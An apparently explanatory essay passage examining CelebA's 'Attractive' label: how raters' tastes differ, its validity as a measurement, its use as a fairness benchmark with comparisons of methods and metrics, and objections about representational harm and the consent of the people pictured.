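The beholder index in its usual form also leaves out generosity, which matters a great deal for a yes-or-no label because generous raters say yes more often. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) looked for the main ways about 750 raters differed in their judgements of faces. The largest had a correlation above 0.99 with each rater's average score, which means that people differ most in how attractive they find faces in general.

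*An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness*, which analyses nearly 135,000 attractiveness ratings, gives an idea of how large this difference is. The standard deviation in how generously raters scored overall was 15 points, compared with 9 for how attractive the faces were rated. If all the raters had used the same cutoff score for "yes", the answer could have depended more on the rater than on the face. Older raters also scored faces about 10 points higher than young ones did, so an older group of annotators might have labelled many more of CelebA's faces "Attractive".

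### Where private taste comes from

Private taste, if it is more than noise, could come from genes or experience. Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues (2015) used twins to find out which. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and non-identical twins about half, while both kinds usually grow up in one home. A strong genetic influence would therefore make identical twins agree much more than non-identical twins, while a strong influence of the home would make both kinds agree closely.

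Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes the experiment. The researchers used the answers of more than 35,000 website visitors to develop an efficient test of individual preferences, then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rate 200 faces. Even identical twins often disagreed, and the researchers concluded that most of private taste comes from experiences unique to each person. They mention friends, social encounters, faces in the media and perhaps a first boyfriend or girlfriend. They estimate that a person's preferences "agree about 50 percent, and disagree about 50 percent" with those of others.

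Bignardi and colleagues put the heritability of individual face preferences at 22% in that experiment and 30% in a second twin sample. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, and it can be roughly estimated as twice the gap between the correlations for identical and non-identical twins. Bignardi and colleagues also re-analysed the original ratings of faces, scenes and abstract images. Averaged over all three, the ratings correlated at 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people. Two people who share a womb, a home and a genome therefore have only somewhat more similar tastes than unrelated people do. Friends may also influence one another. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) reports an experiment by Bronstad and Russell in which people in close social groups,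 such as friends and relatives, were more likely to agree about a face.

Even if CelebA's fifty annotators were of similar age and from one country, their private tastes would therefore have differed. But the twin studies provide little evidence about what the annotators had in common because of where they grew up. Both samples came from the Australian Twin Registry, and an influence that reaches nearly everyone in a country can't explain differences between people within it. Detecting that influence requires a comparison between countries.

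### Chinese and Western European viewers

The most relevant comparison is *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The study included 40 white Western European and 40 Chinese men, with a median age of 23. The Chinese men had lived in Britain for less than six months. Software generated 1,950 random variations on the average face of a 25-year-old woman, and each man rated every variation from 1 to 9 over two or three days. Half of each group saw faces of their own ethnicity, and the rest saw faces of the other ethnicity.

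Zhan and colleagues then related each man's ratings to the shape and colouring of the faces he had seen. If his scores rose as chins became more pointed, his model included a preference for pointed chins. This produced 80 models, one for each man, instead of two group averages.

Both groups generally preferred smaller faces, more prominent foreheads and darker eyelids than average. The Europeans also preferred poutier mouths and darker, redder skin, and the Chinese men preferred higher nose bridges, more pointed chins and lighter skin. Group averages and individual preferences accounted for similar amounts of the variation among the models. Zhan and colleagues measured this variation from zero, the point at which a feature makes no difference to a rating, so the part they attribute to the group averages appears to include preferences that both groups share, and therefore to overstate the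 influence of culture.

The Chinese participants are a fairly good match for CelebA's annotators, who were reportedly people aged 20 to 30 in mainland China, but the experiment's faces match CelebA's less well. In *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?*, Böhlen and colleagues describe global celebrities as strongly Western in appearance and the labelling as "an awkward exercise in cross-cultural exchange". The closest equivalent in the experiment is the group of 20 Chinese men who rated Western faces. They also preferred high nose bridges and pointed chins, but their preference for light skin was weaker than that of the men who rated Chinese faces.

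Nobody has tested CelebA's annotators, but they may therefore have given somewhat more weight to noses and chins than European annotators would have. Zhan and colleagues studied only heterosexual men, whereas CelebA's annotators included women. The faces in their study were all synthetic, female, hairless and expressionless, while about 42% of CelebA's images carry the "Male" label and its celebrities have hairstyles, make-up and smiles.

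*A data-driven test for cross-cultural differences in face preferences* (2019) supports part of the result. Chinese and white British participants used the information in faces differently, at least when judging women. The paper acknowledges that earlier research found strong agreement between cultures. It attributes the difference in findings to earlier researchers having tested only characteristics that existing theories picked out.

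The two results are compatible. Viewers from two countries can agree about most faces in a varied collection because they share broad preferences, yet disagree about noses. Zhan and colleagues made every face that of a 25-year-old woman, which removed differences in age and sex that their two groups might well have agreed on. Their experiment shows that culture affects what people find attractive, but it can't show how many of CelebA's labels would be different if Europeans had assigned them.

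### What the label is a measurement of

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the general form of the argument. Many things that computer systems are supposed to predict, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, can't be observed directly. The paper borrows the social science term "construct" for such things. To measure a construct, somebody has to choose a procedure that stands in for it, called an operationalisation. The procedure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if those results capture the construct.

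In CelebA, the construct is attractiveness. The operationalisation is to show a photograph to an annotator, ask a question whose wording is unknown, and write down 1 or -1. The usual tests turn out as follows:

- Test–retest reliability: whether an annotator would answer the same way again. This is the very information that the beholder index requires, and CelebA's file does not contain it. The collection's duplicate pictures can't fill the gap, because nobody outside the company knows whether the same person labelled both copies.
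- Face validity: whether the labels look plausible. Böhlen and colleagues found it easy to spot images that didn't seem to belong in their category. But this compares the annotators' taste with the critic's, so it can't show which of them is wrong.
- Content validity: whether the procedure covers what people mean by the construct. A still photograph leaves out voice, movement and manner. It is also unclear whether "attractive" meant beautiful, sexually appealing or pleasant to look at.
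- Convergent validity: whether the label agrees with other measures of the construct. The evidence so far is poor: in the test by Liu, Li and colleagues, the predicted label correlated only weakly with people's ratings of new faces, though the classifiers may have been at fault.
- Discriminant validity: whether the label is distinct from things it is not meant to measure. About 69% of the female faces and 30% of the male faces carry it, so it is at least partly bound up with perceived sex.

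Jacobs and Wallach also consider consequential validity, which concerns the consequences of using a measurement. Those consequences depend on how the measurement is used, as well as on the photographs and the annotators' answers.

These results depend on what the label is taken to measure. As a measure of facial beauty, it fails some of the tests and lacks evidence on others, but it passes most of them almost automatically as a record of how a group of young adults in mainland China answered. On the second reading, the gap between male and female faces is a finding about the annotators rather than a flaw in the measurement. Park and He take this approach when they ask whether the label reflects different standards for men and women. They point out that women could receive the label more often and still face a narrower standard, if the annotators gave it mainly to women who looked young and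 feminine.

Treating the label as a record of its annotators' taste makes it easier to defend but less useful. A company that wants to know which portraits its customers will like learns little from the answers of fifty strangers. An answer also doesn't always reflect the annotator's own taste, because the annotator may have guessed what the employer wanted or what most people would say.

### Whose taste

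If the label records its annotators' taste, a user of the dataset needs to know who they were. In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), a review of the ethics of paying people to label data, Denton, Díaz and colleagues argue that annotators bring their social identities and experience to the work, so a dataset's creators should choose annotators deliberately and document who they were. Replacing one annotator with another can change the data even when both do the job conscientiously.

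Recording annotators' age, sex and nationality may not be enough to account for their judgments of attractiveness. Böhlen and colleagues cite a literature survey in which Krzysztof Kościński reports that older people prefer older faces, people in stable relationships give lower ratings to unfamiliar men, and people are drawn to faces they have seen before. No dataset could document every such influence, but an anonymous identifier for each annotator would capture much of the combined effect by showing which answers came from the same person.

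The company could easily have kept such identifiers. If one person labelled each image and the 50 annotators divided the work equally, each of them judged about 4,050 faces. Zhan and colleagues needed 1,950 ratings to model one man's preferences. CelebA's yes-or-no labels carry less information than their scores from 1 to 9, and its real photographs are harder to analyse than their synthetic faces, but 4,050 answers would have been enough to attempt a model of each annotator. Without the identifiers, even a stable private taste can't be told apart from noise in CelebA.

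### What a yes or no leaves out

Böhlen and colleagues object that a yes-or-no label doesn't do justice to the many influences on a judgement of attractiveness. The loss is easiest to see with three imaginary faces, which 45%, 55% and 95% of viewers find attractive. A dataset's creators might label each by asking one viewer at random, by taking a majority among five, or by polling everyone:

| Viewers who find the face attractive | Chance of "yes" from one viewer | Chance of "yes" from a majority of five | Label from a majority of all viewers |
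|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 41% | No |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | Yes |
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | Yes |

If the label follows the majority of all viewers, a face that 55% of them find attractive gets the same label as one that 95% find attractive, and the opposite label from one that 45% find attractive, even though viewers judge the 45% and 55% faces almost alike. Polling more people can't fix this, because the creators lose the information when they convert a percentage into a yes or no.

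Asking one viewer per face produces much noisier labels. About one time in five, the face at 45% would get a yes and the face at 55% would get a no. But a model can average such labels over many similar faces and learn a probability of 0.55 for faces like the one at 55%. Under a majority vote of all viewers, every such face would get a yes, and the model would learn a probability close to 1.

CelebA's creators never said how many people labelled each image, so nobody can say what a probability from a model trained on it means. If one annotator labelled each image, an output of 0.9 is an estimate that 90% of the annotators would call the face attractive. If the labels came from majority votes, it is closer to 90% confidence that most of them would, perhaps by a narrow margin. The output looks the same in both cases.

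Even the percentage of people who find a face attractive can hide a division between the sexes. In a group with equal numbers of women and men, the total is 55% whether the face appeals to 55% of each sex or to 90% of the women and 20% of the men. In the second case, a product designed around the average would suit neither sex very well.

### Labels that keep disagreement

The most direct remedy is to publish every answer instead of one per image. Each row of the file would hold an image, an anonymous code for the annotator, the answer and perhaps the date. A separate file would list each annotator's age, sex and country. Anyone who wanted a yes-or-no label could still compute one, but would have to state the rule they used. If each annotator also labeled a few hundred images twice, researchers could work out the private share of taste for the collection.

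A model can then learn from the share of annotators who said yes, used in place of the 1 or 0 in the cross-entropy loss. For a face that 55% of annotators call attractive, the loss is 0.69 if the model outputs 0.55 and 1.38 if it outputs 0.95. With a majority label of "yes", the losses for the same two outputs are 0.60 and 0.05. The majority label thus pushes the model's output towards 1, even though the annotators were almost evenly split.

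A model can also take the viewer into account. One part might score the face for everybody, another might adjust for how generously each annotator rates, and a third might learn individual preferences. The model would then make predictions about a specific group or person, such as the share of Chinese women in their twenties who would call a portrait attractive. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* even visualizes a single person's impressions.

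*Deep Models of Superficial Face Judgments* (Peterson et al., 2022) explicitly models people's impressions of faces. Peterson and colleagues collected more than a million judgements of over thirty attributes, from perceived age to trustworthiness, and trained models to predict how people would on average judge a new face. A high predicted score for trustworthiness means that the face tends to look trustworthy to people like the raters, whether or not the person is trustworthy. The average leaves out individual taste, but it still describes how viewers judge the face.

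Twenty answers per image cost about twenty times as much as one, and a detailed record of the annotators creates a risk to their privacy. For an attribute like eyeglasses, the extra answers would mostly be wasted. For "Attractive", a smaller collection with many answers per face would probably be more useful than 202,599 images with an unknown number of answers each.

### How much shared taste remains

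Supporters of a shared standard can point to the same studies. Raters shared 64% of stable taste in Vienna and 69% in the British experiment with unknown celebrities. CelebA's faces include both sexes and a wide range of ages, and such variety tends to raise agreement. If the annotators were like these raters, they shared most of their stable taste.

The reply is right that the labels are far from arbitrary, but the percentages describe only stable taste, after the researchers have set aside noise and differences in how generously people score. A single annotator's answer also reflects noise and generosity. Shared taste made up 45% of the total variation in the Viennese women's scores, so on that evidence more than half of what goes into one person's answer is something else.

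Much of the shared taste in a varied collection of faces may be a preference for young, female and smiling faces, traits that CelebA already labels. In *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness*, raters scored older faces about 17 points below young ones, women's faces 5 points above men's, and happy faces 6 points above neutral ones. Accounting for such characteristics reduced the variance between faces by about two-thirds. The reduction might be smaller in CelebA, because the study's photographs included angry and disgusted expressions, which are rare in celebrity portraits.

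The missing identifiers make the reply stronger when it is applied to trained models. If the company assigned images to annotators at random, their individual tastes largely cancel out in training, as noise does, and a model learns what the fifty had in common. If each annotator instead labelled all the pictures of particular celebrities, each celebrity's labels would reflect one person's taste, and a model would be less accurate on new celebrities because it would have no information about which annotator had labelled them.

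## The view that a benchmark target need not be true

To test a method for making models fairer, researchers need a label that a model can learn and that is more common in one group of people than another. They train a model on the label without the method, measure how differently it treats the groups, then apply the method and measure again. "Attractive" suits this purpose whether or not it is true of anyone. A method works if it stops a model from relying on a person's apparent sex to predict the label, regardless of how good the annotators' taste was.

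### Why fairness researchers chose this label

Roughly half the faces in CelebA are labeled "Attractive", but the label is strongly correlated with "Male", since about 69% of female faces and 30% of male faces carry it. A model trained on the label can improve its accuracy by using sex as a predictor, which gives a fairness method a bias to correct. *FAIRER* (2023) describes an ordinarily trained model as "prone to predict males as less attractive".

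Sattigeri and colleagues had a further reason for using "Attractive" when they tested Fairness GAN in 2018. They wanted a label that resembled a hiring decision, in which some people get a favourable outcome and others don't. Most of CelebA's attributes just describe a face, and "Attractive" was the only one that "relates to a human decision of some sort of quality". They say that the label has shortcomings, take it to represent the labeller's judgement, and use it as a stand-in for a decision like hiring.

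*SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) continues the practice. It chose as targets the CelebA attributes that correlate most strongly with "Male" and "Young", except for a few that correlate too strongly, such as heavy make-up. The resulting targets were "Attractive", "Big Nose" and "Bags Under Eyes".

The strongest version of this view is that a comparison between methods requires only that every method gets the same images and labels, even if the labels follow an arbitrary rule. Kolling and colleagues take roughly this position when they write that they used attractiveness "as means instead of ends". The usual alternatives are not obviously better. Fabris and colleagues examined the three most popular fairness datasets, which concern income, reoffending and credit, and question their use as general benchmarks because of contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and coding mistakes.

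### Three definitions of fair treatment

Much depends on how researchers measure unfairness. Let $Y$ be the label, $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer and $A$ the sensitive attribute, here 1 for faces labelled male and 0 for faces labelled female. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a large comparison of fairness methods, list the standard definitions, of which three come up repeatedly with CelebA:

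- Demographic parity: the model says yes equally often in both groups, or $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$.
- Equal opportunity: among faces labelled "Attractive", the model says yes equally often in both groups, so that $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=1)$ is the same for $a=0$ and $a=1$.
- Equalised odds: the same holds among faces labelled "Attractive" and, separately, among faces without the label.

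Demographic parity does not use the labels. The other two compare error rates, so they depend on what counts as an error. The difference is easiest to see with a model that copies every label perfectly, which the table below compares with two other imaginary models. The table uses the base rates above and gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Female and male faces marked attractive | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Gap in false positives | Accuracy |
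|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 69% and 30% | 39 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Copies every label, then adds enough male faces to equalise the rates | 69% and 69% | 0 | 0 | 56 | 84% |
| Always says yes | 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53% |

A model that copies the labels exactly has no equal opportunity gap and satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no errors against them. It also labels more than twice as large a share of female faces attractive as of male faces. Whether that is fair depends on whether the annotators were fair, which error-based measures can't test because they count errors against the annotators' own labels.

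Suppose the annotators were stricter with men and called 30% of the male faces attractive, when the standard they used for women would have given 50%. A model that applied the women's standard to everyone would label as attractive about 29% of the male faces that lack the label, and each of these would count as a false positive. This model would therefore score worse on both accuracy and fairness than one that reproduced the double standard exactly, which would get a perfect score on both.

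*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) sorts CelebA's attributes by how the annotators seemed to have applied them, judging from examples. It classes "Attractive" as "gender-dependent", meaning that annotators seem to assign it differently depending on the person's perceived gender. The paper illustrates this category with "Young", since the men with that label look much older than the women with it. It classes earrings as gender-independent, even though far more women wear them, because the annotators seemed to apply the same standard to everyone.

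That distinction affects what a benchmark tests. A model can detect earrings without using sex, so a method that weakens the link between its predictions and sex removes a shortcut and leaves the task intact. If the annotators judged men and women differently, a model has to use sex to match their "Attractive" labels, and weakening that link makes its predictions match them less well. However, the only evidence for a double standard is the researchers' own inspection, and they don't show examples for "Attractive".

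### What equal rates assume

Demographic parity avoids treating the annotators as correct, but it needs a justification too. One possible justification is the factual claim that attractiveness is equally common among the men and women pictured, so any difference in the labels must come from the annotators. Another is the principle that both groups should receive a benefit equally often, regardless of the labels. That might make sense for job interviews, but it is harder to say what benefit a celebrity gets from a "yes" in CelebA.

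Knowing what caused the gap in the labels would help in deciding whether to require equal rates. If the annotators applied a double standard, equal rates would partly correct for it. If the gap comes from how the women are styled and posed, equal rates would make the model mispredict what viewers think.

Researchers can't avoid the choice by asking for everything at once. Suppose a model satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ that are the same for both sexes. In a group where a share $b$ of faces carry the label, it says yes to a share $tb + f(1-b)$. The difference between the two groups is therefore

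$$(t-f)(b_{\text{female}}-b_{\text{male}})$$

The second factor is about 0.39 in CelebA, so the product is zero only if $t=f$. In that case the model predicts "Attractive" equally often for faces with and without the label, and so has learned nothing about it. Any useful model that satisfies equalised odds on "Attractive" must therefore predict it for a larger share of women than of men.

Majee and Iyer choose equalised odds. They argue, correctly, that a model can reach demographic parity by deliberately misclassifying people, and that equal opportunity overlooks unfairness among people without the label. But they introduce their work by saying that networks absorb the social biases of human annotators, and under their measure, the ideal is agreement with those annotators.

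### What the early methods achieved

Fairness GAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces synthetic images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Sattigeri and colleagues had the first network produce an "Attractive" label with each face, and trained it so that a third component couldn't predict the face's sex from that label. They then trained a new classifier on the synthetic data and tested it on real images with their original labels.

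Without this treatment, the classifier missed 42% of the male faces labelled "Attractive" and 12% of the female ones. Sattigeri and colleagues give the equal opportunity gap as 0.29, though these two rates would make it 0.30. One version of the treatment aimed at demographic parity and another at equal opportunity, and both reduced the gap to 0.23. Most of the reduction came from worse results for women. In the equal opportunity version, the share of female faces missed rose from 12% to 21% and the share of male faces missed rose slightly, to 44%, so neither group fared better by the equal opportunity measure even though the gap shrank.

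What they report as "demographic parity" is actually the difference between the two groups' error rates, which falls from 0.045 to 0.026. This is closer to a measure that Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, call overall accuracy equality. The published error rates make it possible to work out how often each classifier said yes:

| Classifier | Female faces marked attractive | Male faces marked attractive | Demographic parity gap |
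|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| Parity version | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Equal opportunity version | 66% | 27% | 40 points |

The untreated classifier therefore had a wider gap than the labels, and both versions only narrowed it to about the size of the gap in the labels. The difference in definitions matters even more for skin tone, which Sattigeri and colleagues annotated themselves by looking at one picture of each celebrity. They write that CelebA "already has excellent demographic parity" on skin tone. The standard definition compares the share of each group that the classifier called attractive, which was about 52% for light-skinned faces and 32% for dark-skinned faces.

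Ramaswamy and colleagues also generated extra faces, but used a single network for all attributes, which builds each face from a list of numbers. They found changes to these numbers that flip a face's predicted sex without changing its predicted target label, and added 160,000 pairs of such faces to the training images. Each target label then appears equally often with men and women, at least among the synthetic faces.

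Kolling and colleagues combined a network trained on the human labels with networks trained on geometric ones. They tried more than 10,000 ways of weighting the four networks and published three. Their comparison with the earlier methods looks like this:

| Method | Error rate | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness GAN | 27% | 0.23 |
| Latent-space de-biasing | 21% for female faces, 18% for male faces | 0.20 |
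| Ensemble with the smallest gap | 29% | 0.05 |
| Intermediate ensemble | 22% | 0.14 |
| Most accurate ensemble | 20% | 0.17 |

The ensembles look clearly better than the network trained only on human labels, but Kolling and colleagues report two inconsistent figures for that network's gap between the sexes. They define the gap as the difference in false negative rates, the share of positively labelled faces that the model misses, and report it as 0.292. The difference in true positive rates should be the same size, because the two rates for each group add up to one, but they report it as 0.176. The accuracies they give for each sex are compatible with either number. The most accurate ensemble removes about 40% of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy if 0.292 is right, but almost none of the gap if 0.176 is right.

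A small gap also means little by itself, because random answers would have no gap. The network trained on facial symmetry has a gap of about 0.09, but it matches the human labels only 51% of the time.

### Two papers from 2026

SHaSaM, a method Majee and Iyer published in February 2026, changes which images a network compares during training. It starts with a set of faces that share a label and a sex, for example women labelled "Attractive". It then finds men with the same label who look as different as possible from these women, and women without the label who look as similar as possible to them. Training pulls the network's internal descriptions of the first two sets together and pushes those of the third away, so the network learns to group faces by label rather than by sex.

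With ordinary training, the equalised odds gap on "Attractive" was 27.8 points and accuracy was 79.6%. SHaSaM weakened the link to sex, reducing the gap to 5.5 points, and raised accuracy to 81.3%, averaged over three runs. This is a real improvement, but by the formula above, a model that is right about 81% of the time, both on faces with the label and on faces without it, would still call the women attractive about 25 points more often than the men.

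In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, posted in June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi also predict "Attractive" with gender as the sensitive attribute, but they aim for demographic parity. They want a company to be able to change how strict a model is about fairness after training it, for example when a regulator changes the rules.

Their starting point is an existing method that estimates each face's probability of carrying the label and then uses a different cut-off for each sex. If $p_m$ and $p_f$ are the shares of male and female faces, the most accurate cut-offs for a given limit on the gap have the form

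$$c_m = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{s}{2p_m}, \qquad c_f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2p_f}$$

where $s$ grows as the limit gets stricter. With CelebA's proportions and $s=0.1$, a male face needs a probability of only 0.38 and a female face needs 0.59. The male cut-off moves further because there are fewer men, so changing the answer for one man shifts the men's rate by more.

In this example, the model predicts "Attractive" for a man with an estimated probability of 0.40 but not for a woman at 0.55. Equal rates require this kind of unequal treatment whenever the estimated probabilities differ between groups. Sattigeri and colleagues mention a continuing debate about whether automated decisions may use group membership in this way.

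Sakata and Fukuchi add a training step that moves borderline faces close to the strictest cut-off. Loosening the limit slightly then changes the answers that reduce accuracy the most, so the model recovers accuracy quickly. They score each method by the area its trade-off between accuracy and parity covers, with higher scores being better. On CelebA, their method scored 0.82 and the next best scored 0.77. Training took about 50 minutes, and changing the limit afterwards took about 0.05 seconds.

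### Whether the rankings hold on other targets

A defender of the benchmark can accept all the problems with the measures and still argue that only relative performance matters. On this view, if one method leaves a smaller gap than another on "Attractive", it is probably the better method, whatever the gap means. Researchers can test this by checking whether methods rank in the same order on other targets.

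Majee and Iyer tested the same methods on all three of their targets. The table shows equalised odds gaps between the sexes in percentage points, with earlier methods under their published abbreviations:

| Method | "Attractive" | "Big Nose" | "Bags Under Eyes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHaSaM | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| FSCL | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| MFD | 7.4 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| FD-VAE | 15.1 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| LNL | 21.8 | 10.7 | 5.0 |
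| GRL | 24.9 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary training | 27.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| SupCon | 30.5 | 20.7 | 20.8 |

SHaSaM and FSCL rank first and second on every target, and ordinary training and SupCon rank last, but the order in between is less stable. MFD does far better than LNL and GRL on "Attractive", yet both beat it on "Bags Under Eyes". Its advantage on "Attractive" also disappears when the sensitive attribute changes from "Male" to "Young". Choosing MFD over LNL because of "Attractive" alone could easily be a mistake.

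"Big Nose" isn't a very independent check, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found its labels inconsistent. Annotators apparently disagreed about the many medium-sized noses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered "Bags Under Eyes" reasonably consistent and gender-independent, and the order changes most on that target. One such target is not enough evidence to attribute the change to how annotators applied "Attractive".

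The order changes more between datasets. Sakata and Fukuchi compared five methods on four prediction tasks, and these are their scores for the trade-off:

| Method | "Attractive" (CelebA) | Aged 30 or over (UTKFace) | Income (Adult) | Reoffending (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFB, their own | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| EPO | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| FairBayes | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
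| FairBiNN | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| YOTO | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

FairBiNN ranks fourth on "Attractive" and first on UTKFace, another face dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute both times. This difference is unlikely to be chance, since GFB beat FairBiNN in most of the five runs on CelebA and lost to it in most of the runs on UTKFace. But the datasets differ in their images as well as their targets, so "Attractive" may not be the cause. On COMPAS, the scores vary so much between runs that the order of the top three is uncertain.

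Smiling and hair colour would make better targets because viewers can usually agree about them. Monnier and colleagues used both in April 2026, with sex and "Chubby" as the sensitive attributes. Their method removed 96% of the statistical dependence between predicted hair colour and group membership, and reduced accuracy by at most 9.1%. So CelebA can serve as a fairness benchmark without "Attractive". However, they didn't compare their method with others on these images, so the experiment provides no ranking to compare with the ones above.

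Han and colleagues used the right design to answer the question. They ran the same methods on "Attractive", "Smiling" and "Wavy Hair", and on eleven other datasets, in more than 45,000 experiments. "Smiling" is almost as evenly split as "Attractive", since about 48% of images have it. Han and colleagues conclude that HSIC, a method that had not been a popular baseline, gave the best trade-off among those they tested. They also warn that some widely used fairness datasets don't reliably show any unfairness to correct, and such datasets can't be used to rank methods.

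"Attractive" has the advantage of leaving more room for methods to differ, because ordinary training leaves a gap of 27.8 points on it, compared with 15.0 on "Bags Under Eyes". But researchers can create a large gap with an uncontroversial label. Majee and Iyer did something similar with UTKFace, predicting gender with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. They selected training images so that one ethnic group had two, three or four times as many men as women and the other group had the reverse, then tested on balanced images.

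The same could be done in CelebA with eyeglasses, by training mostly on men who wear them and women who don't. On a balanced test set, both sexes would have the same base rate, so a model that matched every label would satisfy all three definitions. The right answers would be clear, but success on such a test wouldn't guarantee success elsewhere, because an artificial correlation may be easier to remove than one that arises from how people dress, pose and judge each other.

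## The view that machines should not be given this label

More raters, better records of who they were and fairer training methods might improve the "Attractive" label or the models that learn it, but some people think software shouldn't judge people's attractiveness at all. They have several objections, and not all of them apply to every use of the label. A model may present an opinion as a fact, its labels may harm groups of people even when they match what viewers think, and the people in the pictures may never have agreed to be rated.

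### Opinion presented as fact

A model trained on CelebA gives a face an attractiveness score such as 0.93, which looks like a measurement and contains no information about the annotators whose opinions it reflects, whereas when a person calls a face attractive, everyone knows whose opinion it is. Böhlen and colleagues raise this concern in *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* They contrast physical properties such as distance and weight with matters of taste, which used to be left to people and depend on factors that are hard to formalise.

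Böhlen and colleagues also expect automation to change the standard of beauty. Software predicts age more reliably than attractiveness, and youth is a large part of what people find attractive, so youth could become a stand-in for beauty. They call the possible result a new form of "computationally enabled ageism". To show that youth is easy to predict, they note that even their simplest network was 78% accurate on CelebA's "Young" label. But about 77% of CelebA's images carry that label, so always answering yes would have done almost as well. Nobody has tested here whether developers will substitute youth for beauty.

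A developer can answer much of this objection by having the model report how particular viewers would judge a photograph. The statement "Young adults in mainland China would probably have called this photograph attractive" can be true or false. But it would be awkward in an app. HowHot, a service from 2016, rated the sexual attractiveness of anyone who sent in a selfie, and its users presumably wanted a verdict on their looks rather than a description of the training data.

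### Harm from accurate labels

A more careful description doesn't help if the label does damage when it is accurate. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, make this argument about image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to pictures for search or for blind users. They separate two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly loses opportunities or resources, such as jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system casts some social groups as inferior to others, which affects the standing of everyone in the group, including people who aren't in the pictures. Katzman and colleagues describe four forms of it:

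- Reifying a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, as when software sorts everyone into male or female by appearance.
- Stereotyping spreads an over-generalised belief about a group, for example by tagging female doctors as nurses.
- Demeaning a group suggests that its members deserve less respect.
- Erasing a group means failing to recognise its members or the things bound up with their identity.

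Their examples of demeaning include beauty labels. A system that applies "beautiful" to fewer pictures of one group treats that group as worthy of less esteem and reinforces beliefs about which features are beautiful. The untreated classifier in the Fairness GAN experiments did this when it labeled light-skinned faces attractive far more often than dark-skinned ones. Greater accuracy would not have removed the difference if the annotators had the same preference.

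Appearance labels can also stereotype people. Some tagging systems tend to describe men by profession and women by looks. Katzman and colleagues consider this harmful even if every tag is correct, because it suggests that appearance matters more for women.

These two examples lead to opposite conclusions about CelebA, where far more female than male faces carry the "Attractive" label. The "beautiful" example suggests that men are harmed because they receive less esteem, while the example of professions suggests that women are harmed because they are reduced to their looks. Katzman and colleagues define representational harm by its contribution to existing social hierarchies, so the difference in rates isn't enough to establish which reading is right. How software displays its answers also matters. A model trained on CelebA rates every man and every woman, but a photo app that showed only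 the positive labels would put the word "attractive" beside women more than twice as often as beside men.

The fairness methods tested on this label mostly compare error rates or rates of positive answers between groups. They can narrow the gaps, but they can't show whether rating people's looks was reasonable. Some researchers go further and treat physical attractiveness as a property that nobody can determine from a picture, which would make the label a problem wherever it appears. This is easier to accept for trustworthiness than for attractiveness, because how a face strikes viewers does depend on how it looks. But a picture can't determine whose judgement should count.

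Attractiveness scores can cause allocational harm as well. *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025) lists possible uses including screening for acting and modelling agencies, targeted marketing by cosmetics companies and choosing profile pictures. A biased score in an agency's software could keep someone from getting work, regardless of its effect on their group's standing.

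### What experiments have found

Katzman and colleagues use examples and social theory to argue for representational harm, but don't measure its effects. Three of them later helped test some of those effects in a study of gender stereotypes in image search, *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Surveys in the study showed that only some machine errors reflect stereotypes and that people find some errors more harmful than others. In experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see errors that reinforced a stereotype, went against one or were unrelated to one.

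Participants, especially women, found errors that reinforced stereotypes more harmful, though these errors barely changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Some errors that went against stereotypes felt worse to men, possibly because the men saw them as a threat to their masculinity.

Experiments therefore support the claim that stereotyped output upsets people, but so far offer little support for the claim that it changes what they think of a group. An experiment could easily miss an effect that builds up over years of exposure, so the second claim remains open. These results are also only weak evidence about "Attractive", because Wang and colleagues tested errors in image search, while the objection to beauty labels also covers correct labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm can't be the only guide to which errors developers should fix.

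### Consent

Böhlen and colleagues report that CelebA's images came from online sources "where copyright allowed". Copyright usually belongs to the photographer or an agency, so permission to copy a photograph does not mean the person in it agreed to be rated, and nobody appears to have asked the 10,177 celebrities in the dataset.

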